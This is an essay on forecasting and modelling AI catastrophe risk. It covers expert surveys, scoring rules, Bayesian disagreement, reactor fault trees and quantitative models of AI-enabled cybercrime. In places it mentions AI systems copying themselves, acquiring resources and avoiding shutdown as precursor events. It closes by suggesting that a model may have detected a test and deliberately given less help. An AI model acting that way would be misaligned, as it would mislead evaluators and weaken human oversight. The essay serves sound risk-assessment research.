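A reader of the essay showed how two people with nearly the same beliefs can report very different numbers. Alice and Bob both expect AI to take control of the future from humanity without killing everyone. Alice reports a 90% chance of doom because she counts the loss of control, while Bob reports 5% because he counts only extinction. Alice concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge, although he puts the chance of losing control at 95%. The misunderstanding is just as hard to see in nines of safety, where their answers are 0.0 and 1.3.

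Scholars draw the line in different places too. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that analysts worry at least as much about some outcomes that would be about as bad as extinction but leave people alive. For lesser disasters, *Extinction of the human species* cites one definition of a global catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at 10% of the world's population, about 80 times as many. Extinction is a very demanding standard. Scientific American notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A forecaster could therefore think such a plague quite likely and still give extinction a tiny probability.

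The date and the conditions matter as much as the harm when defining the event. In a survey after a 2022 forecasting tournament, 78 skilled forecasters gave a median chance of 1% (2.0 nines) that humanity would be extinct by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and 3% (1.5 nines) that it would be extinct by 2200 under the same condition. Without that condition, their median for extinction by AI by 2100 had been 0.225% (2.6 nines). A forecaster could give all three estimates without contradiction.

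Conditions also include what people do about the danger. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that the chance of a ruinous asteroid impact is lower if the estimate allows for attempts to deflect the asteroid. A government deciding whether to prepare needs the estimate without those attempts. The reader could find no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a product, but went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI. A minister can ask for the risk under each of two named policies and use the difference to decide between them.

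The last requirement is a way to judge the outcome. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) specifies a number, a cause and a closing date. Its 76 forecasters put the chance at 2%. Hardly anyone would be left to record a yes, but the forecasters are all estimating the same event. Another method is to name a judge, as in a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists.

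Defining an event more precisely can make the forecast less relevant. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at 96%, but the question defines a match by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think exam results are weak evidence of what AI will do to the world.

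A definition by outcome, such as a population below 5,000, covers even causes that nobody has thought of, but forecasters can only weigh the causes that occur to them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this limit the central weakness of AI risk analysis, and blame it partly on a habit of inferring future disasters only from past ones. They propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios, to give a fuller set of events to assign probabilities to.

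### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the most elaborate attempt to put well-defined questions to well-chosen people. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years.

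Participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and explaining them in writing. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they rewarded long-range forecasts using reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicts what the other participants will say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives these medians.

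| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Nines, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.4 |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.9 |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 1.7 |

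Three-quarters of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a range of 0.25% to 12% for the middle half of the experts, so the two ranges overlap.

The medians also depend on who took part. Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risks may well be more worried about them than their colleagues are.

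The answers may also depend on the scale. In a separate survey of the public, the organisers asked for the risk of extinction as a percentage in one version and as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, in another. The median answer was about a million times lower in the odds version. The examples printed beside the question may have caused some of the difference, because people tend to stay close to numbers they have just seen. One of the institute's staff expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view, but the tournament did not test this. Asking forecasters to answer in nines might therefore change their estimates, even though converting a finished estimate into nines does not.

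Four months of argument changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if the participants had methodically weighed clues about the future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Some participants instead blamed the format, which relied on slow written comments from teammates they knew only by username.

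The organisers tested that complaint in the spring of 2023, in a study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end each side could state the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

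The same 22 people came much closer together when the question changed.

| Event caused by AI | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | In nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 2.9 and 0.7 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 2.0 and 0.5 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 0.5 and 0.4 |

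So the sceptics doubted that AI would wipe out humanity within 77 years, but they were not confident that it would turn out well. The typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. Reporting only the top row would give readers a poor idea of what the sceptics believed.

### Why track records cannot settle the dispute

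A natural way to choose between 3% and 0.38% is to trust the group with the better forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

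The accuracy results don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and across all 38 questions the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Faster AI progress would not remove the disagreement either. In the survey after the tournament, supposing that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

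Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record could not expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks, because scoring rules usually penalize such exaggeration very little. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 1% for an event that doesn't happen loses 0.0001 under the first rule and about 0.01 under the second.

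In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, each answer a different set of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G does the same, except that G reports 1% for anything lower, even a one-in-a-million risk. F is plainly the better forecaster, and the aim is to work out how many forecasts it would take to show this.

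Write *ε* for G's floor of 0.01. The floor affects only a share *ε* of G's questions, one in a hundred. On those, working out the averages gives F an expected advantage of about *ε*/4 under the logarithmic score and *ε*²/3 under the Brier score. Spread over all the questions, the advantage shrinks to

*ε*²/4 = 0.000025 (logarithmic) and *ε*³/3 = 0.00000033 (Brier).

Luck affects scores far more than F's advantage does. Most questions have middling probabilities, so even a perfect forecaster scores well on some and badly on others. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. Luck therefore moves the average score over *N* forecasts by roughly √(0.1/*N*), which equals F's advantage when *N* = 0.1/(advantage)². That is about 160 million forecasts for the logarithmic score and 900 billion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor keep only the powers of *ε*, which gives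 1/*ε*⁴ (a hundred million) for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score.

The arithmetic is right, but the set-up makes the task unnecessarily hard. If F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 out of 100, so luck on those questions doesn't affect which of them scores better. About 100,000 shared questions would then give F a 95% chance of coming out ahead under either rule. Only about a thousand of these would have true probabilities below 1%. Roughly five of those events would happen, compared with the ten implied by G's forecasts. An examiner who could identify the thousand in advance would not need the other questions.

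Gross exaggeration becomes apparent even sooner. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, either the forecasts were too high or something with a 5% chance has occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call such errors undetectable. The errors are undetectable only in the usual mix of questions, which contains few about rare events.

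By the same reasoning, a hundred questions could distinguish between the tournament's two medians. If events of a certain kind each have a 3% chance, the probability that none of a hundred happens is about 5%. If each has a 0.38% chance, it is 68%. This test would need a hundred independent events similar enough to extinction by AI for success in forecasting them to count, and nobody has found any. Good calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes that Alexander reported for Samotsvety, is a reason to listen to a forecaster, but the tournament's results so far give no sign that forecasters who are better at ordinary questions favour either side.

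Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range has a reason to report the upper end. However, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that on each of four extinction questions, between five and eight superforecasters in the tournament answered exactly zero, which amounts to claiming infinitely many nines of safety.

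There is less reason for the suspicion than there seems, because the rule rewards people for reporting the average of their range. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, the average is about 1%. A decision-maker who wants to minimise expected loss should use that average, even though it may feel too high to someone who leans towards the smaller number.

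Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, so there is no need to wait for an outcome. Its inventors found that it produced forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies as good as those from ordinary scoring. In the tournament, the forecasters who scored best on this measure gave low estimates. The median estimate for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, less than a tenth of the median for all experts.

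Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. The top group of experts contained only five people. Superforecasters and experts were equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and superforecasters came out ahead only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another. The method also relies on effort bringing people closer to the truth and on their having no better way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for AI. Effort may turn up little evidence, and now that the organisers have published the medians, anyone who enters the next tournament can use them to guess the others' answers, so a high score may show only that someone knows the community well.

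### Whether more evidence would help

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (February 2026) gives a more general reason for the stalemate. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific approach would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact is canonical, even though no scientist has seen one, because scientists keep correcting their estimates with routine observations of orbits. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power.

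The argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences given evidence. A person multiplies their prior odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. The odds change more the further this ratio is from 1, and don't change at all if it equals 1.

Suppose one model of AI predicts disaster in the second half of the century and gives each of the next ten years a 99.9% chance of passing safely. Another model gives each year practically 100%. Ten safe years would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.999¹⁰, or 0.99, for the first model relative to the second. A pessimist who gave the first model 80% would lower that to 79.8%, and an optimist who gave it 10% would lower that to 9.9%. The table adds two stronger pieces of evidence for comparison.

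| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Pessimist's credence in the gloomy model | Optimist's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 80% | 10% |
| Ten safe years | 0.99 | 79.8% | 9.9% |
| Moderately reassuring | 0.5 | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| Very reassuring | 0.01 | 3.8% | 0.1% |

Strong evidence narrows the gap between the two people's probabilities from 70 percentage points to fewer than four, but the gap in log odds stays the same. The pessimist's odds are 36 times the optimist's in every row because both people multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio. A plot of the dispute in log odds will therefore show no progress even when the evidence has nearly settled it. Percentages are the better guide here because expected loss depends on the probability itself.

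People will often disagree about the ratio too. In the essay's example, a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software. One observer takes this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and becomes more worried. Another expects the scare to lead to regulation in time, and becomes less worried. If enough of the evidence is like this, the two may disagree more as they learn more.

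The essay compares a worldview to a programming language to explain why forecasters start with such different probabilities. A theory that takes few lines to write in one language can take many in another. A common rule for setting priors halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit in its description, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. The essay supposes that disaster has a short description in the language of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects misaligned AI to end in catastrophe, and a long one in the language of Bostrom, who has compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

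This is a good account of why years without a catastrophe have persuaded nobody, but several of its claims are too strong. According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the priors. That is true only if the pessimistic model assigns almost no risk to those years. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of a thousand safe years is about 1 in 23,000, so such a run would practically refute the model. Survival to 2101 would clearly count against a model in which AI will probably kill everyone by 2100. The essay's point does hold for the next few years, when people must decide what to do.

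Besides counting safe years, researchers can test how AI systems behave when they have a chance to deceive someone or resist being switched off. On the essay's account, rival camps will read the results in opposite directions, but its only example is invented. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sceptics and a concerned group how they would respond if, before 2030, an independent evaluator found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Finding such abilities would make the sceptics more worried, and failing to find them would reassure the concerned group. This evidence would bring the camps slightly closer. The essay's claim about programming languages is also untested, since it assumes, without measuring, that translating between the two worldviews takes a great many bits.

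Some people define an existential catastrophe as the *permanent* loss of humanity's potential. No observer could ever confirm such a loss, because humanity might recover the year after they stopped watching. Any test that gives an answer after a finite time must therefore misjudge some possible futures, and the essay proves that reducing these errors requires an ever longer test, containing information that no computation can supply. This is a serious problem for that definition but not for "fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100", which a census could settle. However, this simpler question leaves out Alice's worry that people might survive but lose control for good.

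### Agreeing on precursors

As a remedy, the essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on precursors, observable events that would have to come before the catastrophe. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human help. The camps must also agree whether the event would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Otherwise each can explain it away, as with the security flaws.

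Rosenberg and colleagues had already tried something close to this. Their participants and staff proposed about 250 events that might happen by 2030. For each of the 33 most promising, participants estimated how likely it was and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if it happened. One of the best was the evaluator's finding about self-copying AI. The researchers expected that learning whether it happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

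Part of the reason is mathematical, because a coherent person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance of evidence that would raise their figure to 1%, they would already be above 0.1%. The camps also wanted to know about different things, the concerned group mostly about progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics mostly about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Even when people agree on the event, they can read its wording differently. Asked whether an AI will "resist shutdown", someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a machine defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality.

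An expected 5% is small for eight weeks' work, but it is an average over mostly unsurprising outcomes. A precursor is more useful as a warning. If the camps have agreed that a certain test result would double their estimates, a government can plan how it will respond when that result arrives, without first deciding whose priors were right.

### How many digits the forecasts support

Forecasts of extinction by AI are far too imprecise to state in tenths of a nine, as Tao did. The middle half of the experts' forecasts runs from 0.9 to 2.6 nines, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by 0.9 nines. Even the choice of which respondents to count changes the last digit. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% (2.4 nines) among everyone who answered and 0.225% (2.6 nines) among those who also completed the later survey.

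The "8" in 0.38% reflects the particular set of answers collected and carries no information about AI. Such a forecast justifies at most one significant figure as a percentage, so about 0.4% for the superforecasters and about 3% for the experts. In nines, the tenths should be dropped, and even a whole number is often too exact, since the experts' 1.5 nines could round to one or two. Most of the experts' answers fell roughly between one and three nines or, in more familiar terms, between 0.1% and 10%.

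## Estimating the risk from records and models of failure

Engineers and scientists can often estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened by counting smaller or simpler events that have happened many times. They use a theory to get from those counts to the chance of the catastrophe. Other people can check both the counts and the theory, which they cannot do with a forecaster's hunch.

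### Extrapolating from small asteroids

Nobody has seen an asteroid a kilometre wide hit the Earth, but small ones arrive all the time. The planetary scientist Peter Brown and colleagues (2002), in *The Flux of Small Near-Earth Objects Colliding with the Earth*, used eight and a half years of satellite records of small asteroids exploding in the atmosphere. If *E* is the energy of an impact in kilotonnes of TNT, they found that the average number per year with at least that energy is roughly

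*N* = 3.7 ÷ *E*⁰·⁹.

A tenfold increase in energy therefore makes an impact about eight times rarer.

| Energy of the impact | Average interval from the formula | Nines of safety for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megatonne | 135 years | 2.1 |
| 10 megatonnes (roughly the Tunguska explosion of 1908) | 1,100 years | 3.0 |
| 100 megatonnes | 8,500 years | 3.9 |
| 75,000 megatonnes (an asteroid about a kilometre wide) | 3.3 million years | 6.5 |

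Nines suit this subject because each tenfold increase in energy adds 0.9 nines, which makes a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of energy, whereas the same risks as percentages range from 0.7% to 0.00003%.

The bottom row goes far beyond the evidence, because a kilometre-wide asteroid has more than a million times the energy of anything in the satellite records. Astronomers can check it by counting large asteroids with telescopes and calculating how often such orbits lead to a collision. They get roughly one impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid every half a million years, which is several times the rate the formula gives.

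The telescopes also show which asteroids are coming. One impact every half a million years is a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, but astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids of this size, and none is on course to hit us in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%, so the risk for this century is closer to 1 in 100,000. This number is a credence about a single century, but it is based on a frequency and a set of measured orbits, and anyone who doubts it can check both.

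The estimate of what would happen after such an impact is weaker. No society has lived through one, so scientists depend on climate models to work out how far dust and soot would dim the Sun and how many harvests would fail.

### A small fault tree

Reactor designers in the early 1970s had no series of small meltdowns to extrapolate from, so they turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that would produce it. The usual tool is a fault tree. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. An event tree runs forwards from an initial fault, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to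 the possible outcomes.

A reactor core can melt in two broad ways. Cooling water may escape and the emergency cooling may then fail. Or a disturbance may require the reactor to shut down, and then either the shutdown system or the system that removes the remaining heat may fail. (Fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops.) The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Chance |
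|---|---|---|
| Cooling water escapes | – | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Emergency cooling fails when needed | – | 1 in 100 |
| Melt after loss of water (AND) | 0.001 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Disturbance forces a shutdown | – | 1 in 10 per year |
| Shutdown system fails | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| Heat removal fails | – | 3 in 10,000 |
| One or the other fails (OR) | 0.0001 + 0.0003 | 4 in 10,000 |
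| Melt after a disturbance (AND) | 0.1 × 0.0004 | 4 in 100,000 per year |
| Core melt by either route (OR) | 0.00001 + 0.00004 | 1 in 20,000 per year |

Engineers multiply the probabilities of the causes at an AND gate and add them at an OR gate. Strictly, they should also subtract the chance that both causes at an OR gate occur, but it is negligible here. The method works because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, even if no core has ever melted.

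Multiplying two chances of failure is correct only if the second is the chance of failure *given* that the first failure has happened. Suppose the emergency cooling has two pumps, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred, as in the table. But if there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, in which a flood or a burnt cable disables both pumps at once, the emergency cooling fails about six times in a hundred. The chance of a melt after loss of water rises sixfold, and the total doubles to 1 in 10,000.

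The tree can also be incomplete. The estimate will be too low if the tree leaves out a route to the accident and too high if it leaves out a safeguard, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal either mistake.

### The Rasmussen study and what happened next

The first large test of the method was a study of American nuclear power plants, known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed it from 1972 to 1975 for the Atomic Energy Commission and then its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates of the chance of an accident had varied wildly, and one official wondered whether they should attempt a calculation before they knew how to do it.

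In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or 4.3 nines of safety per reactor per year. The public heard more about the executive summary's estimate that, with 100 plants running, a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion per year. A table there compared this with 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, and a chart compared the plants with meteors. The comparison of deaths counted only those soon after an accident, so it left out later cancers. The team gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

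American reactors of this type had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record alone shows little, because even if the true rate had been 1 in 67 per year, there would have been a 5% chance of no melt in that time. The remaining factor of 300, from 1 in 67 to 1 in 20,000, came entirely from the trees.

The NRC concedes in its short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), that the summary presented these low probabilities with more assurance than the data allowed. Critics attacked the study so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and they were certain that its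 error bounds were "greatly understated".

Their reasons were that the team had too little data, had used some incorrect statistical methods, and had dealt poorly with common-cause failures. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team believed. Other mistakes tended to make the estimate too high, such as giving no credit for people's ability to improvise, which the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown during a fire in 1975. Nobody could say which errors were larger. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

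One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further, doubting that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a melt was well below the limit set by experience. In his view, nobody should rely on the factor of 300.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and admitted that the peer review had been inadequate. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC also said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. The power industry's researchers disagreed. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which sides with the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study's average estimate is probably 12 times too high. But it agrees with Lewis that the study understated the uncertainty, and finds the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

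On 28 March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the study's estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt within that time was about 2%. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, it was about 10%. If the industry's researchers were right that the true rate was 12 times lower than the study's estimate, it was about 0.2%.

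| Record | Reactor-years (approximate) | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Cores that melted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to March 1979 | 400 | 0.02 | 1 |
| United States to 2026 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World to 2026, three best-known accidents | 20,000 | 1 | 5 |

The five cores are those of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Their rate of one in 4,000 reactor-years is at the top of Rasmussen's range. The five melts were not independent, because a single tsunami cut off the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima. If the melts had been independent, the chance of at least five under the central estimate would have been about 0.4%, which would be strong evidence against that estimate. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance of at least three accidents is about 8%. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design that the team never studied, and without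 it the record would not be surprising. The core-melt figure was therefore probably too low, by a factor of perhaps two to five, but it was not absurd.

The trees were better at identifying sources of risk than at estimating the total. Rasmussen's team had found that disturbances, small coolant leaks and human error contributed much of the risk, and Lewis's group complained that the NRC was neglecting all three. The Three Mile Island accident began with a disturbance, continued with a valve that stuck open and leaked coolant, and became serious because operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. An earthquake set off the Fukushima accident, a common-cause failure of the kind the reviewers thought the team had underrated.

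The death figure is now the most outdated, mainly because of which deaths it counted. About thirty people died within a few months of the Chernobyl accident, while estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands.

Stating the estimate in nines would have made its uncertainty easier to show. A factor of five either way is 0.7 nines, so the team could have written "4.3, give or take 0.7". If Lewis's group was right that the error was much larger, readers could at least have seen at once that the digit after the decimal point was meaningless. They can't see this kind of uncertainty in a figure like "one in 5 billion".

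### Taking apart a crime instead of a machine

An AI model has no parts like pumps and valves, whose failure rates engineers can look up. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers make a modern AI model by fitting billions of numbers to data, not by assembling parts that somebody designed and understands. Companies mostly test what a model can do, but the paper objects that an ability is only a source of risk. A test score doesn't show how likely harm is or how much there would be.

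Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, therefore split the crime someone might commit with AI into parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out six steps.

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a success does. Split the chance of success further, using AND and OR gates.
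3. Estimate every factor without AI, from incident records and case studies.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could do the test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, to produce a spread of possible totals.

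A made-up example shows the reason for estimating the factors separately. Suppose a hundred groups each make ten attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $1 million of harm per success. Together they cause $20 million of harm a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by only 20%, the total roughly doubles. Errors also multiply, so if the experts' estimate of every factor is twice the true value, the total is 16 times too high.

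In the fifth step, experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. To test whether reviewers of the baseline were paying attention, the researchers gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons for those three. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, although this was one person in a field with plenty of data.

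*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the steps to nine kinds of cyber attack. In seven, the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected annual losses. With a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the chosen benchmarks, expected losses were much higher still. The increases came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios, and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

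These results rest on less human judgement than the method suggests. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model played five imaginary experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

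That casts doubt on the two scenarios in which AI appeared to *reduce* the risk. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline. When a few very costly attacks make up much of the expected loss, trimming the top of the range lowers the average, even if nobody believes that attacks have become less dangerous. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

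Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because experts can see which factor they disagree about. This is an advantage over asking for p(doom), where two people may differ by a factor of a hundred without knowing why. The models can also be checked against later events. If one predicts that damage will rise to ten times its present level and the damage does not change, something in the model needs correcting.

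Even for cybercrime, the records and models are incomplete. Attackers do not publish their failures, so success rates are uncertain. The models leave out defenders' responses and probably understate rare, enormous losses. The measure of AI ability also goes out of date quickly. The best system in the study could do 55% of the tasks in one benchmark, but by July 2026 the top score was about 93%, too high to tell the leading systems apart.

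The gap is larger for loss of control. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such scenarios have no baseline without AI. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, say that traditional risk assessment assumes analysts can list the ways a system may fail, an assumption that fits AI poorly. Unlike a pump, which either delivers water or does not, a general-purpose AI can fail in ways that look like success.

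### From companies' wording to expected harm

AI companies have published rules about which abilities would make a model dangerous, but their wording is hard to compare. Google DeepMind referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and OpenAI to removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to translate such phrases into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiplied the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtracted the result of the same calculation without AI, added up the differences, and adjusted the total for how freely people could use the model.

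They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost. The calculation drew on actual tests of ability, including one in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. No model before 2026 had completed it.

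The estimate is less precise than its decimal point implies. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, including the split between types of attack and the effect of restricting access, and they describe the result as a first calibration. Their total is also proportional to the starting figure, the cost of cybercrime, and the range for that cost alone gives totals from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They did not run the simulation that would have added the other uncertainties.

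They also assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI. About $50 billion of the total comes from common, low-skill crime such as phishing, where defenders' own AI is probably most useful. If defenders cancelled all of it, about $18 billion would remain. They place most weight on a modest conclusion, that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. They take that reference figure from a California law. Their central estimate would have to be 68 times too high for this conclusion to be false. That is a large margin, but the estimate depends on inputs that nobody has yet measured.

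When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they stopped before producing a figure. Estimates for cybercrime can be corrected against thousands of incidents a year, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can give a probability for each stage, but there are no records to check those probabilities against.

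The evidence on what AI adds was also thin. In a controlled exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams using an earlier generation of AI models did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's later trials, people scored 1.82 times as high with one model's help and 1.97 times as high with its successor's, but the company judged the model after that slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so the differences between models may be due to chance. The last model may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

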